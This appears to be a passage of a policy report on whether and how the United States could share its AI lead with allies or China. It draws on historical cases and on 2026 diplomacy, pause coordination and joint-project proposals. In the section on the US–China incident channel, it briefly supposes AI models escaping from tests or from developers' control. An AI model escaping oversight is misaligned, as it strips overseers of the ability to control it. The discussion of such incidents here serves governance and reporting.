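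This case supports Jeffrey Ding's view that spreading a technology at home can matter more than guarding it. It is less reassuring about a rival power getting the technology, because AT&T's foreign licensees were in friendly countries. The transistor was also harder to copy than a model. A licensee with the patents and course notes still had to learn to grow pure crystals and make reliable devices, whereas stolen weights can be used without such practice. Algorithmic secrets are more like the transistor, since engineers may need months of practice to use them well.

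### Hughes, Loral and the Chinese rockets

In the 1990s the American companies Hughes and Loral built some of the world's best communications satellites and paid China to launch them, because its Long March rockets were cheap. Rockets carrying Hughes satellites failed in December 1992 and January 1995. A rocket carrying a Loral satellite crashed into a hillside near the launch site in February 1996.

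Insurers wanted a convincing explanation before they would cover more launches, so Loral and its competitor Hughes both helped to investigate. Loral organized a review panel that included Hughes engineers. The panel told the Chinese that their explanation of the 1996 crash was incomplete, and the Chinese then traced the fault to a different part of the guidance system. The companies' shared interest in cheap rockets that worked mattered more here than their rivalry.

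The US government had licensed the launches and could set conditions on them, but parts of it disagreed about what the companies could share. The Commerce Department allowed Hughes to share its findings on the 1995 failure. A House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox concluded in 1999 that Hughes and Loral had given China technical help without the required licenses, and that some of it could improve Chinese missiles. Loral agreed in 2002 to pay $20 million, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed in 2003 to pay $32 million.

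Congress had already reacted in 1998 by moving commercial satellites to the State Department's stricter list of military exports. American manufacturers then lost market share to European ones, although a slump in orders also hurt them. One European company built satellites without controlled American parts, so customers could launch them on Chinese rockets. Congress relaxed the rules in 2013 for most countries but not for China.

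The American lead in satellites survived the leak of rocket advice to China, but the strict export rules that followed weakened it. Strict export rules for AI could weaken the American lead in AI in the same way. The leak resembles the sharing of algorithmic secrets more than the theft of weights, because the advice helped China make its existing rockets more reliable. No one could take that advice back, but it did not enable China to build a Hughes satellite.

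### The atomic bomb and the Baruch proposal

The US government owned the atomic bomb from the start. Companies such as DuPont, which asked for a fee of one dollar, built and ran the plants as contractors but had no right to sell the product. The government could use the bomb, direct further work on it and decide who received it without persuading rival manufacturers.

In 1946, the US government could make an offer about nuclear technology that no government could make today about Claude or GPT on its own authority. That March, a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to the plants that produced material for bombs. Inspectors would then not have to distinguish peaceful plants from military ones, because no country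 would be allowed to run such a plant itself.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge, but only in stages and once the controls were working. Baruch added that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating.

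The Soviet Union instead wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before any system of control, and it refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never put it into effect.

State ownership also left some domestic obstacles in place. In August 1946, during the talks, Congress passed an Atomic Energy Act that put the program under a civilian commission and severely restricted sharing its secrets. Even Britain, a partner in the wartime project, lost most of its access.

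State ownership did not stop leaks either. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who joined the project with the British team under a sharing agreement, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design. Its test in August 1949 ended a lead that had lasted 49 months from the first American test. A single state project with strict security therefore failed the retention test, partly because of Fuchs.

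The bomb and AI are most alike in that stolen information is not enough to build either. Fuchs's information saved the Soviet Union time, but the Soviets still had to find uranium and build reactors, much as a company that learns an American training method still needs chips and electricity. Unlike a stolen bomb, however, stolen weights can be copied and run on as many computers as the thief can find. Baruch's inspectors could also have looked for mines and factories, which are much harder to hide than a copied file.

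## Offers to share a lead: diplomatic record and proposals

A president who offered to share the American lead in AI today would, unlike Baruch in 1946, be promising things that mostly belong to private companies. No president has made China such an offer. Washington has encouraged companies to sell American AI to friendly countries while keeping the strongest models from allies. Its agreements with China have mainly been to talk about risks.

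### What the United States could share

"Sharing" can mean several very different things, and some of them depend much more than others on the companies' consent.

| What the US would share | Whose consent it needs | What the partner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model | The company that runs it | Answers, for as long as the account stays open |
| Model weights | The company that owns them | A permanent copy of one model |
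| Training methods | The company and, in practice, its engineers | Help in building later models |
| Chips | The government can permit the sale alone, but a chipmaker must want to sell | Computing power for any model |
| Safety test results | Nobody's, for the government's own tests of public models; the company's, for unreleased ones | Warnings and better tests |
| A promise to slow down | All the leading companies | Time |

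Access to a model is the easiest of these to arrange with a company because it takes only one willing developer. If an ally needed the model for its power grid, an order under the Defense Production Act might make the developer's consent unnecessary. But either the company or Washington could end the access later, which is the "kill switch" that allies fear.

Giving a partner the model's weights would remove its fear of losing access, because it could keep running the model after a quarrel. But the United States could not take the weights back if it had trusted the wrong partner. Training methods would be worth more than weights once the model was out of date, but engineers would have to explain what they know, and they could resign before doing so.

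The United States has come closest to sharing an AI lead with China through chip sales. Nvidia wants to sell the chips, so a government license is usually enough on the American side, but Chinese companies also have to want them. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under license. He said Chinese companies had ordered few of them while China tried to build its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

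The government can share the results of its own tests on public models, as American and British testers did when they examined Kimi K3 together. But it relies on developers for early access to test unreleased models. If Anthropic expected details of those tests to reach Beijing, it would probably let the testers see less next time.

### Why a slowdown is the hardest promise

The government needs only one company's agreement to promise an ally the use of a good model, but it needs the agreement of all the leading companies to promise China a slowdown. Suppose each of n companies would independently agree to a request with probability q. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − (1 − q)^n, and the chance that all agree is q^n. If q is 80%, a figure made up for illustration, three companies give a 99% chance that at least one agrees but only a 51% chance that all do. With six companies, the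 chance that all agree falls to 26%. Having more companies therefore makes it easier for a government to find a supplier but harder for it to promise restraint.

Real companies watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. Each may agree to slow down if the others do, in which case one company's signature could lead the rest to sign, but one refusal could also lead several others to withdraw. Six companies signed the White House accord in September, though its terms fell far short of a pause.

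The number of companies that must join also depends on how long the pause lasts. A company that keeps working at the usual pace can take the lead if it is behind the front by less than the length of the pause. On Epoch AI's scores from mid-August 2026, a three-month pause would have needed only Anthropic and OpenAI. A six-month pause would also have needed Google DeepMind, xAI, and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba. Meta and DeepSeek, each about 6.3 months behind, would have had to join a seven-month pause.

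The invented country with three developers shows how a holdout could set back the foreign partner. The foreign firm F is 7 months behind A, and C is 3 months behind A. Suppose A, B and F stop for 6 months but C does not. C reaches A's old position after 3 months and is 3 months past it by the end. F is then 10 months behind the best American firm instead of 7, even though it kept its promise.

A Chinese negotiator who foresaw this would want every American company's signature, or a US law binding all of them. Washington would have the same worry about China's dozens of developers. Beijing has more power over its companies, but its internet regulator apparently did not know that several of them were sending customers' requests to Claude.

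Cheating would also be hard to spot. A foreign government cannot easily tell whether a busy data center is serving customers or training the next model, although an ally that loses access to a model knows at once.

### Bargaining at two tables

In "Diplomacy and Domestic Politics", a 1988 article in the journal International Organization, the political scientist Robert Putnam argued that a negotiator plays two games at once. One is with foreign governments, and the other is with the people at home whose support the deal needs, such as legislators, officials, unions and businesses. Putnam called the set of agreements those people would accept the negotiator's "win-set". Two governments can reach a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

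Domestic support for an agreement can take forms other than a vote. In one of Putnam's examples, a debtor country promises the International Monetary Fund that it will cut spending, and the deal fails because the country's labor unions refuse to cooperate. AI developers could undermine a president's deal in the same way. Two-thirds of the Senate might approve a treaty that promised an ally the best American model, and the company that owned the model might still decline to serve the ally. Putnam called it "involuntary defection" when a government breaks its word because it cannot get its own side to carry out the deal. A partner that expects this will offer less in return.

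Limits at home can also help a negotiator, an idea Putnam took from the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose Washington and Beijing are bargaining over a joint pause. Beijing wants six months but would accept anything longer than one. The White House would prefer a short pause but could live with six months, and American companies refuse to go beyond two. The governments can then agree only on a pause of between one and two months. Beijing must accept that or get no pause, so the companies' refusal gets the White House better terms. If the companies refused anything longer than two weeks, there would be no deal.

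Claiming limited power over developers helps a negotiator only if the other side believes it. After June 2026, an American negotiator would struggle to convince Beijing that Washington could not stop a developer, because the Commerce Department had taken Fable 5 off the market in one evening. Beijing would find it easier to believe that Washington could not deliver a model against a company's wishes, because the Pentagon had tried for months to get an unrestricted Claude and failed. American negotiators can therefore claim weakness more convincingly when asked to share technology than when asked to restrain developers. The claim would still be somewhat credible in talks about a training pause, because stopping research is harder than stopping sales.

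A negotiator can also enlarge the win-set with payments. The government could protect companies from antitrust suits or help pay for their computing power in return for a pause. Anthropic must pay its cloud providers even for capacity it doesn't use, so pausing without compensation would be expensive.

A foreign deal can change opinion at home. Putnam's main example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise to world levels. In each country, some officials already wanted the policy that foreigners were asking for, but they could not get it adopted on their own. The employees of AI developers who asked the US government to help pace development are a similar minority. Their opponents' best argument is that China would carry on, and a believable Chinese promise to slow down would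 weaken that argument.

### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program. Under the program, groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages for foreign buyers that include chips, data-center equipment, cloud services, data-preparation systems, AI models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming. Each group names the countries it wants to sell to and says who will build, own and run the data centers. The Commerce Department chooses which packages to support, and federal agencies can then offer loans, guarantees and other financing.

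The companies take part because they expect to make money from foreign customers, with help from the US government. If OpenAI declines to join a package, the package's organizers can ask Google or Anthropic. Rivalry helps the government because the program needs only one willing supplier of each part, so no single company can block it.

One of the order's stated aims is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. A good commercial model may be enough for that. But the packages remain subject to export controls, and the program does not entitle buyers to the best model. A country could buy chips, a cloud service and a public version of Claude through the program and still have no access to Mythos.

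### Foreign access to Mythos

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 and at first chose who received its Mythos model. The White House soon controlled access beyond US borders, according to TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model*, and the European Commission learned it would have to seek American permission. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reported that around the end of April, the White House opposed wider civilian access to Mythos while preparing to expand the government's own use.

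When the government began to relax the June export order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported, and the first organizations to regain access were American. Foreign partners were still waiting when the controls ended, according to Anthropic. The company was no longer under a formal export order, but after the June shutdown it had good reason to wait for officials' approval.

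Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models and criticizing Europe for lacking a strong AI industry. It said the White House judged allies by how much they could help America win the AI race, whereas earlier administrations had stressed shared values and security.

Limits on foreign access also affect the foreign institutes that test AI for safety. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that these limits weaken the evidence about what the models can do and leave the United States no better prepared for a global crisis caused by AI, such as a financial crash. It adds that restrictions imposed just before release do not slow development at the frontier. Both points are sound, though officials may reasonably fear that each new foreign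 user gives spies another way to reach the models. Publishing a test report would spread less capability than giving access to the model.

An ally that wants Mythos therefore needs approval from both Anthropic and Washington. The government has gained a veto over sharing the model, but not the power to make Anthropic share it. In this case, lacking that power has mattered little, because Anthropic wanted to serve foreign partners and officials were holding the company back. So far, the government has been a bigger obstacle than the companies to sharing the best American models with allies.

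Washington can use its veto as a bargaining tool by offering to lift it. If Washington told the European Commission it could have Mythos, Anthropic would probably agree. Promising a model whose owner had already refused the same customer would be riskier.

### The September summit

Xi Jinping visited Washington for three days in late September 2026. The weekend before, the US and China had discussed AI during trade talks, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the discussions as candid and constructive. At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular AI talks, called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and to open a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups might stop disputes from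 growing.

Neither the United States nor China agreed to share models, weights or training methods. Their AI dialogue is for exchanging views on the "risks and benefits" of the technology, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

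The governments had still not explained what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A model breaking into a foreign bank would presumably count as an incident, but one escaping from a test without doing damage might not, even though it could be the more useful warning.

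Chinese officials hoped to use November's AI talks with the United States to agree on a scale of risks and on what makes a loss of control "serious", according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a report from 玉渊谭天, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster. They also wanted rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and in what detail, and on what happens if a government fails to report one. They hoped to bring more countries into the discussion as well.

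Governments run the channel, but they depend on companies for the information. Washington cannot warn Beijing about an escaped American model until the developer has noticed the escape and told Washington. Anthropic's promise to report bypasses and misuse is voluntary, and other developers may be slower. A reporting deadline in an agreement with China would mean little unless American developers had a shorter deadline for reporting to Washington.

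Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that cooperation might move slowly at the federal level and that California could go first. California cannot make treaties, but it can write safety rules for many of the leading developers because they have their headquarters there. Beijing could then learn something about American safety practice without a federal deal. But Congress could override California's rules, so they would be an unreliable basis for a Chinese promise.

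### What followed in November

The next session of the dialogue was due in November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on November 10 that the two sides expected to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in charge. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reported that the plan included no commitment to slow development.

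Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19, but it is not clear whether the AI dialogue held its planned session. Five days later, Abiri (2026), in the Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described the dialogue only as scheduled for that month. Abiri suggested that the dialogue next take up what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a more practical subject than a pause, because each government could apply the rules at home without giving the other any technology.

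The Shenzhen meeting produced a pledge about weapons. AsiaOne reported that Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side has explained how this will work.

A government can make this promise without asking a developer, because it commands its own armed forces. The promise is also a looser version of the limit on autonomous weapons that the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic nine months earlier. As Bessent described it, the pledge covers major operations, so it may allow smaller autonomous attacks. Beijing also has no court in which to enforce the pledge, whereas a supplier could have enforced a contract.

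*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The Commerce Department's new limits on overseas computing power came the same week. Bessent said American developers needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

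### OpenAI's idea of a global body

OpenAI's Chris Lehane has proposed using the lead to build a system of global governance that might include China. The reasoning is that other countries will accept common rules more readily if joining gives them something they lack, and the leader is best placed to provide it.

If such a body only set testing standards, the US government could join under its existing powers, and American companies would lose little by cooperating. If it gave members access to the best models, at least one leading company would have to provide its models. If it could order a pause, it would need every leading company to obey, so Congress would probably have to pass a law.

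OpenAI can offer its own models to such a body, but not Anthropic's or Google's. The leading companies also disagree about the aim, since Anthropic wants the United States and its developers to keep a decisive advantage over China. But Anthropic has said it hopes common rules for American developers could become the start of a template for global coordination. OpenAI and Anthropic could both support shared safety standards while disagreeing about giving China the technology.

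If Kratsios would count common standards as global governance, his statement rules out even the modest version of the proposal for now. In Putnam's terms, the White House itself now does the most to narrow the American win-set, the range of international agreements that could win domestic approval. This also lets OpenAI appear generous without having to decide what it would hand over. Foreign governments would have better reason to take the proposal seriously if OpenAI named the models and the terms.

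### Proposals for joint projects

Some researchers want countries to build advanced AI together instead of sharing what companies have already built. Their proposals differ most in how they treat the companies.

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the strictest version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). A single institution backed by its member states would develop the most advanced AI, and the members would ban everyone else from doing so. Companies could still make narrower systems. The consortium would not need a developer's consent, because refusing to stop would be illegal. The developer's owners would probably have a weaker claim to compensation than if the government had seized the company, because American courts are less likely to treat a general safety rule as a taking of property.

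The proposal explicitly does not address whether such a ban is politically possible, which is a large omission for anyone who wants to use it in negotiations. An American president would have to persuade Congress to shut down the main business of several of the country's most valuable companies before China had shown that it would comply.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a more gradual route. The United States and its allies would form a public-private partnership and carry out the largest training runs in highly secure facilities. They would first agree on a pilot project, run it and increase their investment if it went well. They would "fold in" the remaining projects in a fourth phase and seek agreements with adversaries in a fifth. Belfield argues that a joint project could be safer and more legitimate than one run by large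 technology companies or by a single state.

With the phases in this order, the allies would own part of a pilot that might lag behind private developers until the fourth phase. A leading developer could solve this problem by joining at the start, but its competitors could then take its customers while it adapted to the partnership's rules.

Belfield's main inducement is access to the advanced chips needed for frontier training. The proposal assumes that progress will keep depending on computing power and that only the richest companies and states will soon be able to afford the largest training runs. This inducement has weakened since 2024, because Anthropic has raised a record sum from investors and the leading developers have contracts for years of computing power. A company that can already get chips would want something else for giving up its independence, such as cash, a share of the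 project or the right to sell its models.

A government could also threaten to withhold chips. Under the proposal's domestic regulations, a developer that refused oversight could not build up a large stock of advanced chips. The same rule could push a company into the joint project. If Congress renews the Defense Production Act, American officials might try to apply the rule through the Act's power to allocate scarce materials. But the company could keep using the chips it already had, and it would have time to challenge the order in court.

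The last company to hold out would be in a strong bargaining position. Once its competitors had joined the partnership, it might be the only private seller of frontier models, and its customers would include people who disliked dealing with a government project. The partners could reduce the advantage of waiting by making every company's entry take effect on the same day, but then one refusal could delay the whole plan.

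Belfield suggests that data centers send auditors detailed, anonymous reports on how they use their chips, to check that nobody is training a large model in secret. In one method, auditors send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditors learn nothing about the content of the work. These checks would also help with a slowdown, although they would miss undeclared chips. Belfield acknowledges that the approach would be less useful if better algorithms or distributed training reduced the need for large data centers.

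Barnett and Scher expect a national race to end badly. They say more research is needed on how a centralized American project could bring in other developers, domestic and foreign. They would rather build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere. The switch would give governments more control over holdouts than a voluntary promise could, but governments would have to monitor chips in many countries, and Barnett and Scher rate this approach as difficult to carry out.

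William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought drew on an older example in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In the early 1960s AT&T was a leader in satellite communications and had paid for its own satellite, Telstar. In 1962 Congress provided for a new private company, Comsat, to run the international business instead of AT&T. It set aside half of Comsat's first shares for telephone and telegraph companies, and the public bought the other half. AT&T bought about 29% of the total.

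Two years later the United States and its partners founded Intelsat, an international organization that owned and ran communications satellites. Comsat managed the system and initially owned 61% of it, so the United States could share the service while keeping most of the control. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a competing organization, but China joined in 1977.

Intelsat's benefits to companies were clearer than those in most AI proposals. The carriers received shares in Comsat and could use the new satellites for their own calls. They also had little to gain by refusing, because the government controlled the rockets. AI developers could refuse more easily, since they already have working data centers and billions of dollars in sales. The closest equivalent to the rockets today is the next generation of chips, which a developer can do without for a year or two but probably not for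 much longer.
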